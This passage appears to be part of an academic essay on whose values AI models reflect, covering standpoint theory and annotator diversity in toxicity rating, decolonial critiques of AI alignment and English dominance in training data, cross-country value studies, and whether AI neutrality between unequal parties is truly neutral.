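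Research on hate speech has its own version of the paradox. Many researchers now follow perspectivism, which treats disagreement among raters as information instead of error. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), for example, treats each rating as a valid expression of the rater's perspective. But if no rating can be mistaken, no group can rate more accurately than another, so a researcher who holds this view can't consistently recruit members of a targeted group for their accuracy.

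The usual reply is that partial views need not be equally partial. Two witnesses to a car crash each have a partial view, but one may have stood closer, and the police can check both accounts against the tyre marks without finding a witness who saw everything. The article on Harding's two claims defends a contextualist solution along these lines. People in a dispute normally share some assumptions that none of them currently has reason to doubt, and they can use these as a standard, even though someone may challenge them later. This works less well when the parties share very little. Supporters and opponents of a ban on religious dress may agree on how many teachers it affects but disagree on what counts as a harm.

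A related objection is harder to answer. Encyclopedia.com's *Feminist Epistemology* reports that, according to critics, standpoint theorists can't identify the privileged standpoints without circularity. To know whose standpoint gives insight into oppression, one must already know who is oppressed and how, which is part of what the standpoint was supposed to reveal. Anyone can know some of this, such as who may vote or which teachers have lost their classrooms. But the circularity remains in subtler cases, where people disagree about whether there is any oppression.

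### A weaker version

Feminist empiricists explain much of what standpoint theory explains, but with less theory. They argue that people in different positions come across different evidence, so a group that excludes some of them will miss some of that evidence. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse the full standpoint theory but point out that this weaker claim supports a similar argument. They cite the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who thinks that any empiricist should accept much of standpoint theory, given what the world is like.

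Haraway studied a case that illustrates the weaker version, and González Barman, Lohse and de Regt retell it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, which argues for more varied human feedback. Primatologists used to explain the social hierarchies of apes and monkeys mainly through the males. The active part that females played became apparent only when more women entered the field. The women's own position in a male-dominated society helps explain why they looked at the females, but other scientists had reason to believe them because of how the animals behaved.

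This avoids the bias paradox, because anyone can examine the evidence once somebody has found it. It also supports the more modest conclusion that a person's position is a reason to include them and examine what they point out, but not enough reason to accept what they say. The method is harder to apply to an insulting comment than to a troop of baboons, since it is unclear what observation would show whether the comment is hateful.

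The two versions may also require different panels of raters. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three ideas of a diverse group: one that has equal numbers from each category, one that matches the population, and one that favours people whom society has excluded. They connect situated knowledge with equal numbers, because a wide range of positions brings in more hypotheses and exposes more unjustified assumptions. The advantage thesis gives a stronger reason to favour excluded people.

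The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* reports that the main feminist approaches have converged. *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (Bueter 2024) finds wide agreement that science needs diversity, but adds that diversity achieves little unless institutions also counter epistemic injustice. A diverse panel is of limited use if a majority vote then discards what the minority noticed.

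### Does a group have one standpoint?

Early standpoint theorists often wrote as though women shared one kind of experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists this "false universalism" among the theory's main controversies. Collins's Black feminist standpoint was partly a response to this problem, but the same objection applies to it because Black women also differ by class, religion and sexuality.

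According to the achievement thesis, people reach a standpoint through shared reflection, so the theory doesn't imply that all women, or all Muslims, see things alike. But someone then has to decide who has reached it. Suppose a Muslim woman in Quebec has discussed Bill 21 for years with other Muslim women and supports a limited ban. A theorist might say that she can't have reached the standpoint, because if she had, she would oppose the ban. Under that rule, no evidence could count against the theory. The test has to be what she has done, such as taking part in those discussions, whatever she concluded. Bright defends a version of the theory without the achievement thesis, partly out of concern that the thesis is elitist.

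### Three pools of raters in 2022

How much a rater's group matters in practice is an empirical question. In an early large study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35 rate the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither group. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, giving 382,500 sets of ratings. Raters marked whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and whether it was an insult, a threat, profanity or an attack on someone's identity.

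The average differences were small and went in both directions. LGBTQ raters had about 4% higher odds than control raters of rating a comment as more toxic, while African American raters did not differ reliably from control raters on overall toxicity. African American raters were somewhat less likely to see insults but had about 1.4 times the odds of seeing a threat. These averages cover all the comments, including those about neither group, so they may hide larger differences on comments about the raters' own groups.

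Individual comments sometimes divided the pools completely. All five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters found it toxic to list homosexuality among "deviations from normal human behavior". Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. The control raters may have reacted to the word "gay" more than to the sentence. But the researchers chose these examples from the hundred sharpest disagreements, so they don't show how the pools usually differed.

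On about 12% of comments, each specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. It is hard to say how much of this came from group membership, because two panels of five people from the same pool would also disagree sometimes, and Goyal and colleagues had no second control pool to measure how often.

They also trained a model on each pool's ratings, and no model did best on every test. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' ratings did best on one standard test of hate speech detection but worst on a test drawn from news comments. The model trained on African American raters' ratings did best on the news comments.

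### ModelCitizens

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, extended the comparison to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They took 2,520 statements about these groups from an existing collection of machine-written posts, then had GPT-4o write hostile and harmless conversations around the statements. They kept 4,302 of the results, which brought the total to 6,822 posts.

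The researchers recruited 828 raters in the United States and collected about 40,000 ratings. Six raters judged each post, three from the group it was about (the ingroup) and three from outside that group (the outgroup). They rated how toxic the post would be to the group on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these cases, the outgroup saw harm where the ingroup saw none. This pattern was clearest for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, and also held for posts about Black people. For posts about Asians, the outgroup more often missed harm that the ingroup saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

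Chance alone could produce a figure close to 27.5%. If every rater, whatever their group, had a one in four chance of calling a particular post toxic, two panels of three would reach different majority verdicts about 26% of the time. But chance would not favour one direction, so the lopsided pattern is better evidence of a difference between groups than the total is. A statistical test on the ratings also found differences between ingroup and outgroup raters that chance is unlikely to explain.

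The study therefore gives good evidence that group position affects judgment, and that the direction of the effect depends on the group. This counts against a simple rule such as "marginalized raters notice more harm". A developer who added ingroup raters to catch more abuse would often catch less, at least on posts like these.

The study by Suvarna and colleagues can't show that ingroup raters judge better, because they take the ingroup's labels as correct from the start. They call the outgroup's errors "missed harm" and "amplified harm". Someone who took the outgroup's labels as correct could use the same data to argue that ingroup raters overlook abuse they have grown used to.

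The training experiment has the same limitation. The researchers trained copies of one model on different labels, then tested them on 669 posts:

| Labels used for training | Agreement with ingroup labels on the test |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that ingroup labels may be a more reliable signal. But we would expect a model trained on ingroup labels to do well on a test that treats ingroup labels as the correct answers. Its lead over the model trained on both groups' labels is about two posts, too few to support any conclusion.

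Standpoint theory could also explain a difference in either direction after the fact, so the ratings are a weak test of it. A defender can say that experience taught ingroup raters to spot harm if they see more of it, or to tell a joke among friends from an attack if they see less. Both explanations may be true for different posts.

The wording of the question matters too. If "toxic to the group" means that members would feel hurt, ingroup raters are a sample of those members, and their average answer is good evidence even if they have no special insight. If it means that the post really is hateful, members can be wrong.

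### What membership leaves out

Even three ingroup raters may lack the relevant experience. One post in ModelCitizens calls the hijab a symbol of oppression, and two-thirds of the Muslim raters were men. If the researchers assigned raters at random, a panel of three Muslim raters would include no women about 30% of the time.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving some of the same researchers, raises doubts about whether group membership is a reliable guide at all. It examined slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed as a sign of solidarity. The researchers asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters to judge short texts from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets, 100 for each of three slurs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement within the three sets of raters was 0.15,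 0.06 and 0.21.

The raters came from professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they shared an interest in AI as well as an identity, but they still disagreed. The sample is tiny, and the researchers say it isn't meant to represent anyone. Short texts without context are also hard to judge, because even an insider can't tell who is joking with whom. But sharp disagreement among even a few members is enough to show that the group may not have a single shared judgment.

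Group averages also predict individual ratings poorly. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, built models to predict how particular people would rate toxic content. Adding the raters' demographic groups as an input did not significantly improve the predictions.

The experiment closest to the achievement thesis is Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed's *Activating the Annotator* (2026). They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had relevant experience, such as having migrated. Some people in each half first read about a local dispute, answered a chatbot's questions about their own lives, and received a short summary of their answers. The others went straight to rating.

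Recruiting for experience made no detectable difference to how harmful people found the posts, but the conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5. It also changed people's reasons. In a sample of written explanations, the proportion drawing on the rater's own situation rose from 21% to 51%, while the proportion relying only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Agreement, already very low at 0.11, fell to 0.07.

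This fits the idea that membership alone does little and that reflection matters. It doesn't show that anyone reached a standpoint, because five exchanges with a chatbot are not shared inquiry with other members of a group. The summary may also have attributed the model's words to participants. The conversation also affected people without the relevant experience, who often drew on something else, such as their class or where they grew up. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though the drop in agreement counts somewhat against this. Most importantly, the design provides no way to tell whether the change in the raters' judgments was an improvement.

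### A test with a right answer

Testing the advantage thesis requires a right answer that comes from outside both groups of raters. The author of a post can give one for some questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to share their own social media posts, 729 in total, and mark which of 27 emotions each expressed. Three people who shared the author's age group, gender and race then guessed the emotions, as did three who differed from the author in at least two of these.

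Raters who shared a background with the author did slightly better than other raters, scoring 0.30 against 0.28 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the author's emotions and penalizes wrong guesses. A majority vote of five language models did better than the majority vote of either group. So sharing a background helps a little, but other ways of learning to read people can help more.

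The experiment tests similarity rather than marginalization, since a white man reading another white man's posts counts as similar. Standpoint theory predicts an imbalance between groups. Collins's domestic worker should read her employers better than they read her, because she has to anticipate their moods while they can ignore hers. Researchers could look for this imbalance by comparing how well Black raters read white authors with how well white raters read Black authors. Li and colleagues had too few people in each subgroup for such comparisons. Adding a reflection stage for some raters, ideally with other members of their group, would also test the achievement thesis.

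Judgments of harm are harder to test than judgments of emotion, because a comment's writer knows what they felt but not whom they hurt. Under Goyal and colleagues' definition of toxicity, raters predict whether a comment will make people leave a discussion, and a website could check which raters predicted this best. People who are used to abuse may stay even when a comment hurts them, so it would be wise to ask them about that too. Even a clear result would show only which group predicts hurt most accurately, not whether that group should have priority in a model's answers.

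## Colonial history and the dominance of English in the range of views

Nearly all the raters in these experiments lived in the United States or Canada. A company could recruit raters more carefully and still produce a model that learned mostly from English text and follows rules its own staff wrote. Decolonial critics think a shortage of data explains only part of this situation, and that colonial history also contributed to it.

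### Missing knowledge and ranked knowledge

Coloniality is the persistence of colonial hierarchies of people, languages and knowledge after formal colonial rule has ended. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, an essay from the 1990s, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2017) describes how these hierarchies took hold. Colonizers in Latin America suppressed local ways of producing knowledge but took the knowledge of mining and farming that they found useful. Later they taught parts of European learning to some of the colonized, and it became attractive because it gave access to power. People may therefore keep ranking European knowledge first even when nobody is forcing them to.

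Quijano argues that Europeans noticed differences between other cultures and their own but understood them as "inequalities in the hierarchical sense". For example, European artists took inspiration from African sculpture, yet they classed it as exotic and did not give it the same rank as their own art.

The decolonial critique goes further than the complaint that training data are unrepresentative, which more text from underrepresented regions should help fix. On this view, a model can be trained on such text and still give the ideas in it little weight. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks whether to turn down a job abroad to care for her parents. A model might explain Yoruba ideas of family duty well when asked, yet give her advice that starts from her personal goals and mentions duty only as a "cultural expectation" she may feel. More Yoruba text would not change this if later training rewards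 that kind of advice.

A researcher could test whether a model ranks some traditions above others by giving it the same argument about duty to parents twice, attributed once to Kant and once to a Yoruba elder, and checking whether it treats the first as philosophy and the second as custom. Most published measurements instead compare models' answers with survey responses, which can show that the answers are skewed but not why.

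*The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent pairs of countries internally with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in dozens of countries. Over 903 pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographic distance alone gave 0.25. This suggests that the models contain some information about how values differ, in which case missing data can't be the whole explanation for a skewed answer. But a model that has no information about its user has to start from some default, and having one doesn't amount to ranking all other views below it.

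### From colonial rule to AI companies

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) brought these ideas into AI research in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They call a centre of power that sets norms for a periphery a "metropole", and suggest that large technology companies now play this role. They look for colonial patterns in automated decisions, data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, AI policy and development aid. For example, the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection laws were weaker there than in Britain. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because they thought it neglected their interests.

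Mohamed and colleagues propose that researchers question the assumptions behind their technical work, learn from people at the periphery as well as teach them, and support communities that can contest or own a system. As an example of such learning, they describe how users exposed the limits of a program for scoring toxic comments, leading its developers to improve later versions. They also warn that talk of metropoles can reduce to a contrast between "the West and the rest", and that scholars can end up speaking for the oppressed.

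Their paper predates today's chatbots and contains little about how a model acquires values. Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, takes up that question in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. Varshney accuses AI companies of moral absolutism, meaning that they treat their own ethics as correct everywhere and give other people no real way to change it. A company that keeps its model closed lets customers adjust the model's manner but not its underlying values. Raters in poorer countries have to apply the company's standards and may lose pay if they apply their own. Training also starts from explicit instructions, whereas Hindu tradition mostly teaches morality through stories. For example, someone with a dilemma about a father and son might look for a similar pair in one of the epics.

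The charge is strongest where it concerns control. It is too simple as an account of Western philosophy, and Varshney concedes that some Western philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, rejected universal theories. The point about stories also needs qualifying, because language models are initially trained on an enormous number of them. But companies don't treat those stories as authoritative later, when they decide which answers to reward. One of Varshney's targets was an early set of written principles for Anthropic's model Claude, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version that mostly explains its reasons instead of listing principles. That partly answers the complaint about commandments, but not the one about control, because Anthropic still wrote the document.

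### Varshney's alternative

Varshney builds an alternative on a Hindu distinction between two kinds of dharma, or right conduct. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers common duties, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, while *viśeṣa-dharma* covers duties that depend on a person's role and circumstances. A soldier can believe in non-harm and still kill enemies in battle, and a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to protect a patient from shock.

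To build this into a model, a company would first have to publish its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A community could then teach the model its own values with a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction:

adapted weights = original weights + (tall, narrow table × short, wide table)

If a table of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A correction made from a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table needs only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Communities would share and revise these corrections in a public library. Another program, the "orchestrator", would choose which corrections to apply for each user and situation.

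Low cost matters to Varshney because free access can still exclude people. In the *Mahabharata*, the tribal youth Ekalavya teaches himself archery in front of a statue of a royal instructor who refused to take him as a pupil. The instructor later discovers Ekalavya's skill and demands his right thumb as a fee. An open model would similarly exclude people if only rich organizations could afford to adapt it.

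The proposal would give communities real influence, but it would also give the orchestrator a great deal of power, since the orchestrator determines whose values apply to whom. Even the common duties in Varshney's design are corrections, so someone with the open weights could leave them out. Varshney regards worries about dangerous uses as paternalistic and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk. But that argument dates from 2023, and the risk depends on what a model can do. Varshney also acknowledges that no standard tests exist for context-specific harms.

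### How English gains its advantage

The advantage begins with the amount of text. Most training text comes from fewer than twenty languages, according to Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, who compared the strength of 7,613 living languages offline and online. Their "vitality" score combines a language's number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely it passes to the next generation. Their "digitality" score combines its presence in 159 billion web pages, 64 million Wikipedia articles and several collections of datasets, AI models and language records. They put both scores on a common scale and calculated

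representation = digitality − vitality

A negative result means that a language has less presence online than expected from its strength offline. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has very little presence in the main sources of training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large presence.

Khanna and Li classify 33% of languages as strong both online and offline, 36% as weak in both, 6% as strong only online and 27%, about 2,000 languages, as strong only offline. They call these 2,000 "Invisible Giants" and say they have millions of speakers. That cannot be right, because only about 400 languages have at least one million first-language speakers. The four shares also add up to 102%, and they put 60% of languages above the median for vitality, although at most half can be above a median. The size of the category is therefore unreliable, but the gap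 between languages' strength offline and their support online is real. An earlier survey they cite found that only 33 languages had full support across 143 digital platforms.

The colonial explanation is less well supported. Khanna and Li map the neglected languages and find them concentrated in formerly colonized regions, but they don't separate colonial history from poverty or government policy. Iceland spent centuries under Danish rule, and Indonesia's own leaders chose Indonesian, a form of Malay, as the national language instead of Javanese. A decolonial critic could answer that colonial rule caused much of the poverty, and that the Dutch had already used Malay to administer the islands. Comparing languages in countries with similar incomes but different histories would help separate these causes. For example, Amharic in Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only five years, could be compared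 with the languages of neighbouring countries that were colonies for generations.

Feedback and testing can widen the gap. InstructGPT's data was almost entirely in English, and a developer who tests mainly in English may never notice a failure in Swahili. Khanna and Li expect people to stop using their language with tools that handle it badly and so to write less of it online, which leaves the next model with less to learn from. Their study measured languages at only one point in time, so it can't show that this is happening.

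Translation can change a question before a model answers it. Varshney argues that under colonial rule, Hindus came to describe their tradition as a religion in the Western sense, although it had long been a debate among many schools, some of which rejected the oldest scriptures. A model that translates *dharma* as "religion" turns a question about what someone ought to do into one about faith. A model will also struggle to discuss biology in isiZulu if its isiZulu training text has no words for evolution. This gap resembles those Fricker called hermeneutical injustice.

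A company usually writes one set of safety rules for every country. If it drafted its rules against slurs with American racism in mind, they could catch insults about race in English but miss an insult about caste in Tamil. Such rules can also fail in the United States. Mohamed and colleagues cite hate speech filters that flagged the ordinary speech of Black and queer Americans as toxic. But local rules are not always better. Where homosexuality is a crime, a local rule might forbid advice that a gay teenager needs.

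### What comparisons between countries show

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists many comparisons of models with national surveys, including one that used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset Anthropic built in 2023 from 353 World Values Survey questions and 2,203 Pew Research Center questions. The tested model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named another country, the model's answers moved towards those of people there, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably have the same effect.

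Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, covered 59 countries. They asked models to answer survey questions as members of 2,420 demographic groups, and scored how closely the predicted answers matched the real ones. They then measured inequality between countries:

inequality = standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores / their average

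In an invented example, a model's accuracy is 0.90 for one country and 0.70 for another, so inequality is 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. If a new model scores 0.96 and 0.70, average accuracy rises, but inequality grows to about 0.157. A developer who reports only the average would miss the increase in inequality.

Jian and colleagues tested how well models imitate people on request, so their results concern steerable pluralism and not the views a model gives by default. Models imitated people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Asking in the local language generally helped, but how much depended on the model. Further training in a language helped its speakers unevenly, and training on preferences did not systematically improve accuracy or equality.

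*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares AI advice with survey scores from ten countries. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised imagined users from these countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting the family or group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores for the users' countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, but advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points less individualist than the Japanese score.

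These figures are probably not usable. The paper identifies its survey questions by number, but most of those numbers belong to other questions in the World Values Survey's questionnaire. The largest gaps, on women's careers and marriage, depend on two such questions. Question 75, which the paper cites as a measure of attitudes to women's careers, is about confidence in universities. Question 45, which it cites for divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Japanese respondents are unusually likely to dislike that idea, which could by itself help to produce the Japanese exception.

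Comparisons among the models' answers don't depend on the survey. When the prompt stated the user's country, writing it in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more group-oriented and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. Both effects are small, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference.

### The same crisis in English and Turkish

Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, tested the effect of language in an invented dispute over maritime territory, modelled on the conflict between Greece and Turkey. Six AI models played governments and an international council. They played ten games in English and ten in Turkish, each lasting five rounds, and GPT-4o scored their public statements for coercive language from 0 to 1. The average scores for four of the models show how much they differed:

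| Model | Role modelled on | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | United States | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | International council | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 |

The changes for Llama-4, Gemini and DeepSeek remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral-Large and Qwen3.6-Plus became somewhat less coercive in Turkish, but these changes were not significant after the correction. GPT-4o's result is inconclusive because, with ten games in each language, the study had only about an 18% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

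The two sets of games probably differed in more than language, which was meant to be the only difference. The Turkish briefing used terms adapted to Turkish strategic debate, so some political associations changed too. Each model always played the same role, and Llama-4 may have sounded harsher because Turkish writing often portrays Greece as an adversary. The models also responded to one another, so a change in one could have affected the others. In an earlier version, GPT-5.5 became much more coercive in Turkish. Mehmetcik suggests that OpenAI's multilingual training improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is the older model.

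This study is weak evidence about coloniality, because Turkey was the centre of an empire and never a European colony, and because a model's tone while playing a diplomat is little evidence of its values. But the study gives good reason not to assume that a model tested in English will behave the same way in Turkish. It is also evidence against the idea that switching from English to another language shifts every model in the same direction.

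### Whose local values?

A model could match a country's average opinion so that a company in California does not decide for people there, but countries are internally divided. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of adults in a country think a married woman should give up her job if her husband asks. A woman there who consulted a model that follows the national average would get advice to resign, while her cousin in Sweden would get advice to keep working. The 30% who disagree might include most young women, who would lose advice they wanted because the model was adapted to their country. According to Mehmetcik, a review found that 97.1% of datasets for cultural alignment follow the majority and discard minority views.

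India shows how a decolonial argument can serve local elites. Critics object that Hindu moral philosophy has supported caste and the subordination of women. Varshney replies that people can separate the tradition from both, and that Hindu thought has always included dissent. Varshney also condemns Hindu nationalists for using decolonial language to justify violence against Muslims. That condemnation is right, but decolonial theory needs a way to distinguish Varshney's use of it from theirs, since any government can call criticism of its treatment of minorities a foreign imposition. It could start by asking who holds power inside the country as well as who once ruled it. Varshney's corrections for particular communities avoid relying on a national average, but the same problem can arise within a community, which has its own elites.

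Making a model more fluent in a language doesn't solve this either. Mehmetcik reports earlier research that found no consistent relationship between a model's fluency in a language and its agreement with local values. This is not very surprising, since Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries, many Nigerians argue about politics in English, and Khanna and Li note that language technology still relies on translations by colonial-era missionaries. Improving a model's Swahili is worth doing because it lets more people ask about their health or their rights, but it doesn't show that the model represents what Swahili speakers think.

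Another objection is that many "Western" values have defenders everywhere. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, said that he took liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution. The Indian delegate Hansa Mehta persuaded the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write "all human beings" instead of "all men". Calling equality Western credits Europe with other people's arguments and makes those people's opponents at home seem more authentic than they are. Still, most of Africa was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the declaration, so the declaration's history partly supports both sides.

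Quijano can accept much of this. He wanted people to be free to choose between cultural orientations "individually or collectively", so a woman who rejects an arranged marriage is exercising that freedom. He also hoped that exchange between cultures would produce a rationality that could "legitimately pretend to some universality", and objected to treating one region's outlook as universal without that exchange. Varshney also keeps some common duties, but doesn't explain how people would settle disputes about what they require.

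On this more moderate view, a model could treat both the duty to her parents and the personal ambitions of the woman in Lagos as serious reasons that Nigerians themselves argue about, without treating one as normal and the other as custom. It would not have to tell her what the average Nigerian thinks. Many liberals would agree, so the critique becomes more persuasive but less distinctively decolonial.

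### Regional and non-Western models

Models from different countries may reflect different assumptions. Jeripity Venkata cites Jivan and colleagues (2024), who compared eight models and found that the American ones gave less collectivist answers than the Chinese ones. A user who can choose between American and Chinese models has access to a wider range of views than any single model offers.

But a Chinese model is not necessarily closer to the views of people in Kenya, and may not represent everyone in China. As Mehmetcik points out, Chinese-language text reflects censorship and official narratives, so a model that learns from it could easily leave out the complaints of Uyghurs or Tibetans. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction that poorer countries would become economically dependent on whichever of China and the United States supplied most of their AI software. For those countries,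 Chinese models could mean choosing which foreign power to depend on.

Smaller regional models are closer to what Varshney has in mind. Jacaranda Health continued training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili, then taught it to answer questions about health, farming and other local subjects. It didn't need Meta's approval for each change, as it would have with a closed model. The resulting model, UlizaLlama, still began with text Meta chose, and Jacaranda depends on large companies for its next base model unless someone in the region can afford to build one. Communities may also have good reasons not to supply the missing text, and some claim a right to withhold it.

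## Whether neutrality between unequal groups is neutral

A company might train its model not to side with California, Beijing or anyone else. Many critics think such neutrality is impossible when the parties to a dispute have unequal power, because staying out helps whichever side was already winning.

### The argument and its sources

The argument runs as follows:

1. Two parties to a dispute have unequal power.
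2. If a third party takes no side, the outcome depends on the strength that the two already have.
3. This predictably helps the stronger party.
4. Whatever predictably helps one side is not neutral.
5. Taking no side between unequal parties is therefore not neutral.

In *The Politics of Education*, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire (1985) wrote that washing one's hands of a dispute between unequal groups "means to side with the powerful, not to be neutral". He was criticizing churches, mainly in Latin America, that claimed to stand outside politics. These churches had schools and public authority, so their silence withheld much more help than a passer-by's would. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is closer to the churches than to the passer-by in this respect.

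The best-known version describes an elephant with its foot on a mouse's tail, and a mouse that does not appreciate an onlooker's neutrality. People usually credit it to Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop who campaigned against apartheid. WIST (2011), a collection of quotations, marks it only as "attributed", and This Is Africa traces it to a 1984 book by Robert McAfee Brown. Tutu did say something similar in an interview that year, Carnegie Council's *The Bishop and South Africa*, where he said that "in a situation of injustice there is no in-between position". He was criticizing politicians who had agreed to work inside apartheid's institutions in the hope of changing them, so the remark only indirectly supports a claim about people who stand aside.

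Catharine MacKinnon applies the argument to American law. Since the 1970s, US courts have increasingly required the government to be neutral about the content and viewpoint of speech. In *Weaponizing the First Amendment*, MacKinnon (2020) objects that this neutrality rests on formal equality, which treats like cases alike but is "incapable of reliably distinguishing social dominance from subordination". Her main examples are the court decisions that protected a Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, and struck down a law treating pornography as sex discrimination. In her view, the courts treated practices that subordinate people as if they were ideas in a debate. She contrasts these courts with judges of the early twentieth century, who defended socialists and pacifists partly because the speakers were so weak compared with the state.

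The Daily Beast's *The First Amendment Is for the Powerless and Marginalized* replies that viewpoint neutrality still protects weak groups, because officials who can choose which speech to suppress often suppress the speech of those groups. Southern officials in the 1960s would gladly have used that power against civil rights marchers. A similar worry applies to AI, since a company that gave up neutrality to help the weaker party would also decide which party was weaker.

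Critics often cite Iris Marion Young here too, though she questioned whether anyone manages to take no side, while Freire's argument concerns what happens when people do. According to SuperSummary's *Justice and The Politics of Difference*, a study guide to her 1990 book, Young denied that anyone can adopt a single viewpoint that contains everyone else's. She argued that officials who believe they are impartial therefore rely on their own perspective, which is usually that of dominant groups. If Young is right, a developer's "neutral" wording could be slanted even in a dispute between equals.

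### Aim, effect and degree

The easiest premise to attack is that anything that predictably helps one side is not neutral. A football referee who applies the rules fairly knows that the better team will probably win, but nobody calls the referee biased for that.

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state has neutral aims if it does nothing intended to favour one view of how to live over another. It has neutral effects if its policies leave every such view equally likely to flourish. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that Rawls considered neutral effects impossible, because institutions such as schools always influence which ways of life attract people. Rawls was writing about states, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think the same ideas apply to AI developers.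 On this view, a model that presents both sides' cases is neutral in the sense that matters if it is not intended to favour either.

Critics can reply that the two football teams agreed to the rules and started at nil–nil. Good aims are also easy to claim. A developer who has measured who gains from a policy and keeps it anyway can hardly call the result an accident. Freire distinguished naive people who believe in their own neutrality from shrewd people who hide behind it, and thought that both served the powerful.

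This is a fair reply, but if predictable effects count, then helping the weaker party isn't neutral either, because that also predictably helps one side. The argument therefore shows that no available choice is neutral, but not which choice is right. Anyone who wants the model to help the weaker party, including the critics, needs a further reason.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a middle position. He agreed that complete neutrality is out of reach but held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so a developer can still try to get closer to it. To measure the distance, though, one needs a starting point. Suppose that a landlord has wrongly kept a tenant's deposit, and that the tenant's chance of getting it back depends on what a model does (the figures are invented):

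| What the model does | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|
| Refuses to help anyone | 20% |
| Explains the law to both | 50% |
| Helps only the tenant | 80% |
| Helps only the landlord | 10% |

Whether silence "helps the stronger party" depends on what it is compared with. People who defend silence usually compare it with what would have happened without the model. On that comparison, refusing is neutral, and explaining the law to both people favours the tenant by 30 points. Critics usually start from a dispute in which both people know the law, so they count explaining it as neutral and refusing as favouring the landlord by 30 points.

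### Four disputes

The deposit example also suggests that presenting both cases can help the weaker side more. A landlord with a letting agent and a solicitor learns little from a summary of the law, while the tenant may learn of a deadline or a free tribunal. Fisher and colleagues make the related point that refusing to answer could keep a minority group from learning its rights. So the premise that taking no side leaves the outcome to whoever is already stronger is true of refusal, but often false of even-handed information.

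An AI model that gives landlords and tenants the same help can still leave landlords with the advantage. If the law lets landlords raise rents as they please, a tenant who gets a clear explanation of it learns only that nothing can be done. A tenant who fears eviction may not use a right even after learning of it. And a landlord with 500 flats can have the model draft 500 notices, while each tenant writes one reply.

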